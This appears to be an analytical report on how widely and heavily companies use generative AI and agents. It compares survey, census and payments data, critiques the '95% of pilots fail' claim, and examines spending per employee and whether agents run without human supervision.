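Large companies have got further in scaling AI than smaller ones. Among those with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 54% of respondents reported scaling it across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller companies. The share of large companies scaling agents in at least one business function, such as IT or marketing, rose from 27% to 40%, but it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Most of the increase seems to have come from large companies that were already using agents, because the share of large companies not using them at all fell only from 30% to 27%.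 Across companies of all sizes, 47% of respondents were scaling chatbots throughout the organisation, but only about 20% were doing so with agents. Agents have more potential to raise spending because they use far more tokens than chatbots, but their deployment is at an earlier stage.

Deloitte, another consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only 25% said their companies had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production (live use). This figure doesn't measure how often pilots succeed, because it treats pilots that had just begun the same as those that had failed. It also counts a company with two pilots the same as one with two hundred.

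Fifty-four percent of leaders expected to reach the 40% level within three to six months, but executives' forecasts about AI deserve some scepticism. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had contributed to a reduction.

Deloitte's respondents had made more progress in giving workers access to AI than in reorganising work around it. The share of workers with approved AI tools rose from under 40% to around 60% in a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Enterprise AI Scales Fast, but Structural Change Lags, Study Finds*. But 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, and 37% were using it with little or no change to their processes. Changing how thousands of people work takes much longer than buying them licences, which takes one contract.

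A Recon Analytics survey of more than 120,000 respondents, cited in a sponsored TechRepublic article, also shows agents spreading, as McKinsey's does, but its figures are lower. The share of companies with agents in production rose from 7.2% in August 2025 to 13.2% in December. In the Recon Analytics survey, 63.7% of respondents reported no formal AI initiative, whereas nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents worked at companies that used AI.

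### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known statistic about pilots is much gloomier, with Fortune reporting in August 2025 that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (Estrada, 2025). The figure came from a report by MIT NANDA based on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, according to Digital Health Insights (2025).

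The report's numbers don't support the headline. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated AI systems built for specific tasks, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. The other 95% includes many organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four reached production. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report puts the rate from pilot to implementation at about 83%.

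MIT NANDA caused some of the confusion. Its report says both that 95% of organisations get "zero return" and that only 5% of integrated pilots produce millions in value. These are different claims, and neither follows from the numbers above. The report counted a task-specific system as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A system that saved a modest amount of money could fail this test, and so could one whose effect nobody mentioned in an interview.

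The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even if those organisations had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%, and MIT NANDA warns that its interviews may not represent the wider market. Large companies in the study took nine months or more to go from pilot to full implementation, so many pilots that started in early 2025 could not have finished by July, when the report came out.

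Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, called the report clickbait and complained that it was hard to get a copy. A more important reason for caution is that MIT NANDA has a stake in the report's diagnosis. It blames failures mainly on AI tools that don't remember or learn, and lists its own framework for connecting agents among the technologies that will solve the problem.

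McKinsey's results contradict the claim of zero return. In both its 2025 and 2026 surveys, about 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their company's operating profit. These figures reflect executives' opinions and cover all kinds of AI, but the 2025 survey ran at about the time MIT NANDA published its report. Only 6% said that AI accounted for at least 5% of operating profit and had brought significant value. MIT NANDA's 5% is therefore probably closer to the share of companies with large gains than to the share with any gain.

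Under strict definitions, success was still rare in 2026, at least in healthcare. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026), which drew on more than 60 technology leaders, found that only 4% of health systems had scaled AI with measurable outcomes. In *AI Adoption in Nursing* (2026), a survey of 101 senior nursing leaders by HealthLeaders and the publisher Elsevier, most organisations were still running pilots or using one or two tools. MIT NANDA was right that systems built for particular jobs often stall before they reach everyday use, but its evidence doesn't show that 95% of pilots are worthless.

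### Why pilots stall

Some pilots stall because employees don't want the product. Executives and users surveyed by MIT NANDA rated resistance to new tools as the biggest obstacle they met, followed by concerns about the quality of the models' output. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she kept going back to ChatGPT because she could guide it until she got what she needed. She still didn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Models have improved a great deal since then, so complaints about quality may matter less now.

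A company's data and old software can remain obstacles even as models improve. TechRepublic reports that 61% of companies in a 2024 study said their data was not ready for generative AI, and that nearly 60% of AI leaders see integration with older systems as a main difficulty with agents. Hospitals must also deal with regulation and earn clinicians' trust, according to Digital Health Insights. Deloitte's respondents named workers' lack of skills as the greatest barrier.

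Costs can also stop a project that works. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs. A pilot with 50 users may cost too little for anyone to notice, but giving the same agents to 5,000 people requires a proper budget, and the finance department will want to know what the company gets for it.

Whether a company works with an outside supplier or builds its own system may also matter. In MIT NANDA's interviews, about 67% of tools developed with outside suppliers reached deployment, compared with about 33% of those built internally. The report acknowledges that the companies that chose suppliers may have differed in skill or ambition, so the gap doesn't prove that using a supplier is better.

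### Why stopping can be the right decision

A pilot lets a company find out at low cost whether a larger investment is worthwhile, so some pilots should lead to a decision not to deploy. Suppose a system costs $2 million to deploy, has a one-in-four chance of producing benefits worth $6 million, and otherwise produces nothing. A company that deployed it without a trial would lose $500,000 on average (0.25 × $6 million − $2 million).

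Now suppose that a $100,000 pilot reliably shows whether the system will work. The company would spend the $2 million only in the one case in four where the system works, and its average gain per pilot would be 0.25 × ($6 million − $2 million) − $0.1 million = $900,000. Running pilots would be a good investment even though the company would stop three quarters of them. Real pilots are less reliable than this, and one that drags on for a year without a decision costs more and gives the company less useful information.

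Companies also stop pilots because they were comparing several products and chose another. The chief information officer of a financial company told MIT NANDA that it was evaluating five generative AI systems and would buy whichever adapted best to its processes. If it pilots all five and buys one, 80% of the pilots will count as failures even though the company found what it wanted.

The effect of a stopped pilot on an AI company's revenue depends on what the customer does next. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The software firm then loses a sale, but the developer of the coding model may gain one. A supplier that loses a trial to a competitor can still keep some of the revenue if the competitor's product runs on its model. If the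 customer gives up on the task, the revenue disappears, and any forecast that multiplied the pilot's monthly bill by twelve was too high.

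## How many large companies use generative AI

Some surveys find that fewer than 20% of companies use AI, while others find that almost 90% do. The difference matters to investors because companies that don't yet use AI are possible new customers, while those that already do will bring in more revenue only if they use more of it or pay more for it. Much of the gap arises because the surveys differ in whom they ask, what they ask, and what they count.

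*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US surveys: the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the Real-Time Population Survey of individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Atlanta Fed sends to executives. The table below adds McKinsey's survey and, from Knowledge at Wharton, a survey of leaders at large US companies by the Wharton business school and a marketing consultancy. It also includes payments data from the card company Ramp, reported by its economist Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, and official German figures from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

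| Source | Who supplies the data | What counts as use | Period | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | About 20,000 US businesses per survey | AI in any business function | Past two weeks | Firms | 25.0% (October 2026) |
| German statistics office | Companies with at least 10 employees | AI technologies | Current use | Firms | 37% (2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 people in the US | Generative AI for their job | Current use | Workers | 41% (November 2025) |
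| Ramp | Payments by its business customers | Paying for an AI product | One month | Customers | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 US executives | Any of seven kinds of AI | Current use | Employees at firms that use AI | 78% (November 2025) |
| Wharton | More than 800 leaders at large US companies | Generative AI | Weekly | Leaders | 82% (2025) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people at companies of all sizes | AI at their organisation | Current use | Respondents | Almost 90% (2026) |

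### Ten companies, three adoption rates

Suppose that ten companies have 1,000 employees between them.

| Company | Employees | Uses AI in its business | Employees who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 910 | Yes | 300 |
| B | 10 | Yes | 5 |
| C, D and E | 10 each | No | 5 each, with free chatbots |
| F to J | 10 each | No | None |

Two of the ten companies use AI, so the adoption rate among companies is 20%. Those two employ 920 of the 1,000 people, so 92% of employees work at a company that uses AI. But only 320 people use it themselves, so the rate among employees is 32%. A researcher who asked whether anyone at the company used AI would get a rate of 50%, because of the free chatbots at C, D and E.

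The 92% is an employment-weighted rate, which counts each company in proportion to its number of employees. It includes all 910 employees of company A, although 610 of them never use AI.

In the US, about 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers, according to Allen's figures. An adoption rate that counts every firm equally therefore mostly reflects small businesses, which are unlikely to sign a contract like BBVA's.

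The period measured can also change the adoption rate. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, even if it cancelled after a month. The paper uses "users" only for businesses that pay during a given period.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest in the results, runs the largest of these surveys, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample contains about 1.2 million businesses. Every two weeks the Bureau sends the questionnaire to 200,000 of them, so each business gets it once every 12 weeks. About 20,000, or one in ten, reply. The Bureau weights the replies to represent all US employers, but the results could still be wrong if businesses that use AI are more or less likely to reply than others.

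In a survey that closed on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14% in retail. About 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249.

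These rates have since risen. The overall figure reached 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to 4 October and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% for each of the smaller groups.

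Averaging several surveys is sensible because few large firms reply to each one. At the end of 2025 they supplied 2.2% of the answers, or about 440 per survey. If those firms were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be nearly five percentage points for one survey and about two points for an average of six.

### A jump that wasn't growth

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions". According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, and the new wording raised it to about 18%.

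A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, although its use of AI had not changed. Allen's industry figures fit this explanation. When the wording changed, reported use rose 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but only 47% in professional services. Lawyers and consultants sell writing and analysis, so many could already say they used AI to produce their services.

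Real growth was also far too slow to explain the jump. In the first ten weeks under the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3% to 18.9%. Poleg's *Firms using AI* therefore charts the two versions as separate series.

The change in wording is especially likely to mislead readers about large firms, whose reported rate went from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in early 2026. Read as one series, these figures would suggest that adoption more than doubled in a few months. Under the new wording, large firms' rate has risen steadily, although in September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that seemed to show their AI use falling.

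Comparisons within the new series are safer. The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an increase of 42% in under eleven months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share rose by about a third in eight months.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", with new examples. The first two results after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the 24.6% before it, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

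### Use within companies

From November 2025 to early February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms more detailed questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the answers to estimate that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%.

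The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, such as human resources and customer service, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. The adoption rate counts a firm that uses AI in one function the same as a firm that uses it in all 15.

The Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms said yes. Since only 18% reported using AI in a business function, at least 5% of firms must have had staff using AI without officially using it in any function, like companies C, D and E in the example.

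### Why executives report more

Executives' answers to the Survey of Business Uncertainty imply that 78% of employees work at a firm that uses AI. The Census rate is 18%, and Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is that the two surveys count different kinds of firms. Large firms use AI more, and firms with at least 250 employees supplied 27% of the responses to the executive survey but only 2% of the Census responses.

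Results that Bonney and colleagues published a month later suggest that firm size explains much less of the gap between the two surveys. Weighting the Census answers by employment, as the executives' survey does, raised the rate only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the other 46 must come from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

The executives chose from a list of seven kinds of technology, including robotics and image processing, and a list can remind people of uses they would overlook when answering one general question. Allen also suggests that businesses may think the Census question is about substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes their firms look efficient. Little of the gap comes from Census respondents who don't know what their colleagues do. About one in ten answered "do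 not know" in late 2025, and leaving them out would have raised the rate only from 18% to about 20%.

The Real-Time Population Survey also suggests that the Census figures are too low. In that survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, while Bonney and colleagues found that 41% of employees worked at firms where staff used AI at all. If both figures were right, nearly every employee at those firms would have to use generative AI, which is hard to believe. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but many of the people who fill in the Census form probably don't know how much their staff use AI.

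In Wharton's survey, 82% of senior leaders used generative AI themselves at least once a week, and 46% used it daily. Their companies all had over 1,000 staff and revenue of $50 million or more, so the sample is useful for studying large companies. But these figures don't measure how widely each company uses generative AI, since a leader can count as a weekly user even if nobody else there has access. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, advised taking the survey "with a pinch of salt" because it relies on self-reporting.

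Regular use can also be very light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They also reported that 69% of their firms actively used AI, so surveys of executives can find high adoption even when they come from outside the AI industry.

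### Separating generative AI from other AI

Many adoption rates include companies that use only types of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell. For years, the Census question gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI. A bank that used a ten-year-old machine learning program to spot stolen credit cards could truthfully answer yes without having bought a language model.

In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the employment-weighted rate of use is 78% for any AI and 54% for large language models. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. According to *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, a Brussels Times article on the same statistics, 11.8% of firms with at least ten employees used AI to analyse written language, 9.5% to create images, video or audio, and 8.8% to generate written or spoken language.

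The last two categories are clearly generative AI, but a firm may belong to both, so the share of firms using generative AI in these ways is between 9.5%, if the categories overlap completely, and 18.3%, if they don't overlap at all. In Ireland, the most common use of AI was data mining, at 10.8% of enterprises, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Only 9.3% used AI to generate language, less than half of the 20.2% that used any AI.

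These surveys all date from 2025. The generative share has probably risen since, because chatbots and coding agents are easier to start using than most older kinds of AI. But headlines about "AI adoption" can still exaggerate the number of companies that buy what the leading AI developers sell.

### Companies that pay

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see which customers pay AI companies without surveying them. In October 2026, 56.8% of its customers did, including 44.8% that paid Anthropic and 40.6% that paid OpenAI, with many paying both. The data covers more than 70,000 businesses and includes spending on chatbot and coding-agent subscriptions, API tokens and rented AI chips, according to TechInformed (2026).

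For judging valuations, payments are better evidence than executives' opinions because free use brings in no revenue. Ramp makes the same argument in its *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which calls surveys of adoption "often unreliable". Ramp's index is also good publicity for the company, and it is limited to businesses that chose Ramp.

Ramp's customers are not typical of US businesses. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reported that 50.4% of all its customers paid for AI in March, compared with 80% of those backed by venture capital. Very few US businesses have venture capital backing, and many that do are young technology firms that write software, the work coding agents are built for. If venture-backed companies made up a fifth of Ramp's customers (a hypothetical share), about 43% of the others would have been paying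 for AI. That is still more than double the Census rate at the time, so the other customers are probably unusual too.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overlooked this when its summary stated that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI. It did list other limits of the data. The index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, so a company whose staff use AI only through their existing office programs may not count as an adopter. This could matter a lot for large companies, which often buy through an existing supplier.

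Between July and October, Ramp's rate rose only from 56% to 56.8%, even with a gain of one percentage point in October, while the Census rate rose by about three points over a similar period. Both series could be accurate, because Ramp's customers adopted AI early and ordinary businesses may now be catching up with them. Spending per employee varies enormously among Ramp's customers.

### Evidence from Europe

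Official surveys in Europe also show AI use rising quickly, though levels vary widely by country. In 2025, 42% of companies in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania. Destatis, Germany's statistics office, found that 37% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. The rate was 73% for large companies and 33% for small ones, according to Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026).

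*Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported a much higher overall figure for the same year, with 57% of companies using AI. The official figure is safer to rely on because Bitkom represents technology companies that benefit when other businesses feel they are falling behind.

Surveys can also define AI use broadly. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported that 42% of small and medium-sized companies in an EU survey used "AI and algorithmic management". That category includes systems that help managers schedule staff, which may not involve AI. Most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

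The rate of AI use among large companies is nearly twice as high in Germany as in the United States, although both countries' statisticians use a 250-employee threshold. German companies are unlikely to be that far ahead. Some of the gap may arise because European statistics offices ask about particular technologies, whereas the Census Bureau asks one general question about the past two weeks. The comparison is another reason to think the Census survey misses some use at large companies.

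### The rate among large companies

No official survey gives the share of large companies that use generative AI specifically. The Census average of 40.7% for AI of any kind is best read as a minimum for US firms with at least 250 employees. Official surveys found higher rates in Germany (73%) and Ireland (57.7% in 2025), so the true US figure is probably above half. If two thirds of the large US firms that use AI use language models, as the executives' answers suggest, then at least a quarter of all large US firms use generative AI, and quite possibly half do.

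A firm with 250 employees is a small customer for an AI company worth over a trillion dollars. The contracts that could noticeably raise its revenue come from companies with many thousands of employees, and there is less evidence about them. The Census range of 50% to 60% covers very large firms in only the three sectors most inclined to use AI, and it dates from last winter. McKinsey found a similar level, with 54% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue scaling AI, but executives decided for themselves what counted as scaling.

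A low adoption rate would be better for AI investors than a high one because it leaves more companies to sell to. Universal adoption would multiply the number of large companies using AI by about 2.5 if 40.7% use it today, but by less than 1.4 if 73% do, as in Germany. Under the base assumptions, Anthropic's revenue has to rise about 5.7-fold by 2031 to justify its IPO price. Even with universal adoption, if Anthropic grew only by selling to large companies and kept its present share of those using AI, its average revenue per customer would have to more than double in the first case and quadruple in the second.

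## How heavily companies use it

Adopters range from companies that pay for a few chatbot subscriptions to companies that run coding agents all day. AI suppliers need many more heavy users to reach the revenue investors expect.

### Measures of depth

The table lists the usual measures of how heavily companies use generative AI, starting with the weakest evidence of real use. The figures are for a hypothetical company that has bought a $20 seat for each of its 1,000 employees and pays $2 for each agent task of two million tokens.

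| Measure | What it counts | Invented company, one month | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Seats the company pays for | 1,000 | Employees who never log in |
| Monthly active users | People who used the tool at least once that month | 700 | People who asked one question and gave up |
| Daily active users | People who used it on an average working day | 250 | Whether they did anything substantial |
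| Tasks completed | Pieces of work the AI finished | 20,000 | How large or useful the tasks were |
| Tokens | Text the models read and wrote | 40 billion | Failed attempts, repeated steps and differences in price |
| Spending per employee | The whole bill divided by the whole workforce | $60 | A few very heavy users, and use by the company's own customers |

Completed tasks would be the most natural measure of work, but there is no standard task. A supplier can count a one-line answer and a two-hour software repair as one task each. Staff can also inflate the number, as employees of the Chinese medical-device company did when it gave them a query quota. Tokens are easier to count, but an agent that reads the same file ten times uses more of them than one that reads it once and gets the same result.

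Spending per employee is the most useful measure for judging a valuation, because what customers spend is the supplier's revenue. But an average can hide large differences between employees. If 50 engineers at the invented company ran 16,000 of the 20,000 tasks, the company would spend $660 on each engineer and about $28 on each of the other 950 employees. A supplier hoping to raise the $60 average would need to know whether it could find more people like the engineers or would have to persuade the other employees to change how they work.

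### Microsoft's Copilot seats

In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed for the first time how many paid seats it had for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. It had 15 million, among 450 million commercial subscribers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). By its earnings call of 29 July, it had more than 30 million (Microsoft, 2026). That is the latest count, since in October the company gave investors growth rates but no new user numbers (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

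The commercial base had meanwhile grown to 470 million paid seats, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). Thirty million seats is 6.4% of that, up from 3.3% in January. Microsoft added seats more than twice as fast in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first, which implies that it added at least about ten million in the second quarter. If it added another ten million over the summer, the share would still be below 9%.

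This percentage understates Copilot's reach among office workers. The 470 million seats include those of frontline workers, such as shop and hospital staff, many of whom have little use for an assistant that drafts documents. The Copilot count also leaves out commercial subscribers who use Copilot Chat without a paid licence. These users may become paying customers or may have found the free version is enough.

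It is much harder to establish how many licence holders use Copilot regularly. Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active each month, and said in July that customers were reaching this level in days instead of months. It didn't say how many customers reach it, and a person who opens Copilot once a month counts as active. The company also said that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams", but it didn't define engagement, so this may not mean that licence holders open Copilot as often as their email.

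The October figures also lack a starting number. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella reported that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Outsiders can't work out from this what share of licence holders use Copilot on a given day, or how much of the growth came from new licences and how much from existing holders using it more often. Conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to July. That is better evidence of heavier use, because selling more licences doesn't by itself raise the figure.

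After BBVA's full rollout of ChatGPT, just over half of all staff used it weekly. If people with paid Copilot licences used them at roughly the same rate, about 15 million would do so each week, or 3% of Microsoft's commercial base. The rate could be higher because Copilot is built into programs that people already have open, but Microsoft has a strong incentive to publish a high weekly usage rate if it has one.

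### Spending per employee

Ramp's payments data measures spending, which avoids the problem of idle licences. Although many of Ramp's customers are young technology firms, most spend very little on AI. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, Kharazian reported. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and the median firm within the top 1% spent $10,200.

The table compares these amounts with figures that Ramp released in June. The figures for the top 10% come from Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026), and the rest come from Dina's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (2026).

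| Group | Monthly spending per employee, June release | October 2026 | Increase | October's rate over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% | $196 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | 31% | $9,612 |
| Median firm within the top 1% | $7,500 | $10,200 | 36% | $122,400 |

Kharazian describes growth outside the top 1% as relatively sluggish. That was true in percentage terms in October, when spending rose 9% in the top 1%, about 6% at the median firm and hardly at all in the top 10%. But over the whole period since the June release, the median firm's spending grew slightly faster than the top 1%'s. Growth in the top 1% was also uneven. These firms spent $7,400 per employee in July, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), a little less than in the June release.

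For suppliers, the dollar amounts matter more than the percentages. The median firm's increase was $4.94 per employee, compared with $2,700 for a firm in the top 1%. If all the firms were the same size, a hundred with the median increase would together add less than a fifth as much as one in the top 1%.

The median firm may also use AI less than the figure suggests. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October. If the median covers all customers, including the 43.2% that paid nothing, almost nine in ten paying customers spend more than the median. At a firm with 100 employees, $16.32 per employee comes to $1,632 a month. That would buy standard ChatGPT Business seats for 81 people, or Claude Code for about eight developers at the average cost Anthropic gives. The same spending could therefore mean that most employees use AI or that only a few developers do.

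One percent of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Differences in spending per employee explain much of this concentration. If there were 1,000 firms of equal size, and ten spent $10,200 per employee, 90 spent $801 and 900 spent $16.32, the ten would account for 54% of the total. The real share is higher, presumably because a few firms spend far more than the median for the top 1% or because some of the heavy spenders are also large.

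Kharazian found that the top 1% is mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. He calls the group highly correlated, meaning that the same events would affect most of its members at once. If investors became less willing to fund start-ups, many of these firms would have to cut their AI bills within the same few months. A 25% cut by the top 1% would cost the two suppliers as much as they would gain if all the other firms doubled their spending.

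The top 1% of companies spend $10,200 a month per employee, nearly two thirds of the average monthly pay of a US software engineer, which Huxiu puts at about $16,000. This figure may be a poor guide to what ordinary companies will spend in a few years, because some of the money probably doesn't pay for employees' use. Ramp counts payments for API tokens and rented chips, and a technology start-up may need both to run the product it sells. If a firm with ten employees sells an AI assistant to lawyers and pays $100,000 a month for the tokens they use, it spends $10,000 per employee even if its own staff never use the assistant.

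A bank or a retailer has no such product, so its spending has much less room to grow. If BBVA spent at the top 1%'s rate for each of its 120,000 licence holders, it would pay $14.7 billion a year. At the median firm's rate it would pay $23.5 million, less than the $36 million a year it would cost to give them all $25-a-month licences. The top 10% are a more realistic model for an ordinary company, but at their rate of $801 a month per person, BBVA would still pay more than $1.1 billion a year.

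### Which work the money pays for

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Sales, marketing and all other departments except customer support together accounted for less than 15%. In the Census Bureau's survey, however, adopters used AI most often in sales and marketing. Many companies use chatbots to write advertisements, which takes few tokens.

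Programming involves much heavier use because a coding agent can keep working without help. It can run a test, see that its change has failed and try again. A marketing agent has no equivalent test for whether a slogan is good, so it has to wait for a person's opinion. Menlo Ventures gives a similar explanation for why spending is concentrated in coding and chatbots, where agents can act and check their results.

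Menlo estimates a smaller lead for coding, at $34.0 billion, or 44%, of the $77.3 billion that businesses spend on AI applications. Its estimate combines a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers with a market analysis (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*), so it probably covers more large, established companies than Ramp's does. Also, Menlo's figure measures spending on a type of product, while Ramp's measures spending by engineering departments, which may buy chatbots and API tokens as well as coding tools. Conversely, people outside engineering now write software. At Ramp, they submit 12% of the proposed changes to the company's live code, Huxiu reports.

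Coding tools also show that heavy use by fewer people can bring in more revenue than lighter use by many. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex account for $24.0 billion of Menlo's coding total. At Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, 8 to 13 million developers would generate $24.0 billion a year. As a rough comparison, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at the original list price of $30 a month, and less after discounts.

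The main sign that heavy use is spreading beyond engineering is customer support's share of classified spending, which rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks companies may be deploying models as customer-service chatbots, and he also saw modest growth in spending by executives. It is too early to call the rise in support a general trend, because a few large customers could account for such fast growth from a small base. Engineering spending also slipped from its summer peak over the same period. Support may be worth less per token to the leading developers, because a cheap, fast model can answer many routine enquiries.

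### Do agents work without supervision?

How much usage can still grow depends partly on whether people have to start agents' tasks and check their work. Two sets of data seem to conflict on this.

Agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Menlo Ventures reports. They use 130.9 trillion tokens a week, about seven times as many as people generate through direct use. Agent traffic overtook direct use in early February 2026 and has since grown 37-fold, while direct use has grown fivefold. Menlo has invested in both OpenRouter and Anthropic, and developers who like to try many models are not typical business customers. Agents also now open more than a third of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code, according to Microsoft.

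Sunday's share of the tokens used by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Kharazian reasoned that if agents worked around the clock without human direction, weekend use would be rising and businesses would spread their AI use more evenly through the week than their other purchases.

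Both findings can be true because OpenRouter's figure measures what generates the tokens, while Ramp's measures when they are generated. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot ten questions on a Tuesday, using 2,000 tokens each, and then gives an agent one bug to fix. If the fix takes 1.05 million input tokens, as in the earlier 20-step example, the agent will account for 98% of the engineer's tokens, even though a person started all the work and it all happened on a weekday.

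The strong form of Ramp's inference is harder to defend. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday would account for 14.3% of tokens. If one group of agents works at the same rate every day, and people supervise the remaining use, which falls at weekends, then the share of tokens generated by the round-the-clock agents depends on how much supervised use happens on Sundays.

| Sunday's share of supervised use | Round-the-clock agents' share of tokens, late 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
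|---|---|---|
| 6.5%, the same as card transactions | 42% | None |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| None | 69% | 44% |

Card transactions are a questionable benchmark. They can include hotel bills and automatic subscription renewals, which a company pays even on Sundays, when hardly anyone is at work. If supervised AI use falls further at weekends than card payments do, the 6.3% could include a substantial amount of round-the-clock work. But that work would make up at most 44% of tokens, so Ramp has good reason to reject the idea that agents working nonstop account for most business use.

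The fall since 2025 is weaker evidence. Each row of the table implies that round-the-clock agents lost a large share of use in under a year, just as agents were becoming more capable. More likely, the users changed. Many early adopters were founders and programmers at start-ups, who often work on Sundays, and people with more regular hours have since joined them. Sunday use can also grow while its share falls. If the total number of tokens tripled, Sunday use would nearly double even as its share fell from 9.8% to 6.3%.

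The larger difficulty is that an unsupervised agent can still be busiest on weekdays. A reader commenting on Kharazian's article pointed out that work tends to arrive then. A support agent that answered every enquiry alone would use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday if most customers wrote in on those days. Ramp's own data makes this objection more serious, because it shows customer support growing, and customers rather than employees start a service chatbot's runs. The same reader suggested a better test, which is to record who started each run and who acted on the result.

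Another reader cited AT&T, which has nearly 500 automated workflows in use. Each began under human oversight and gets more freedom only after its accuracy passes the mid-to-high 90 percent range. This suggests that the number of agents can grow quickly for some time before many of them work without human oversight.

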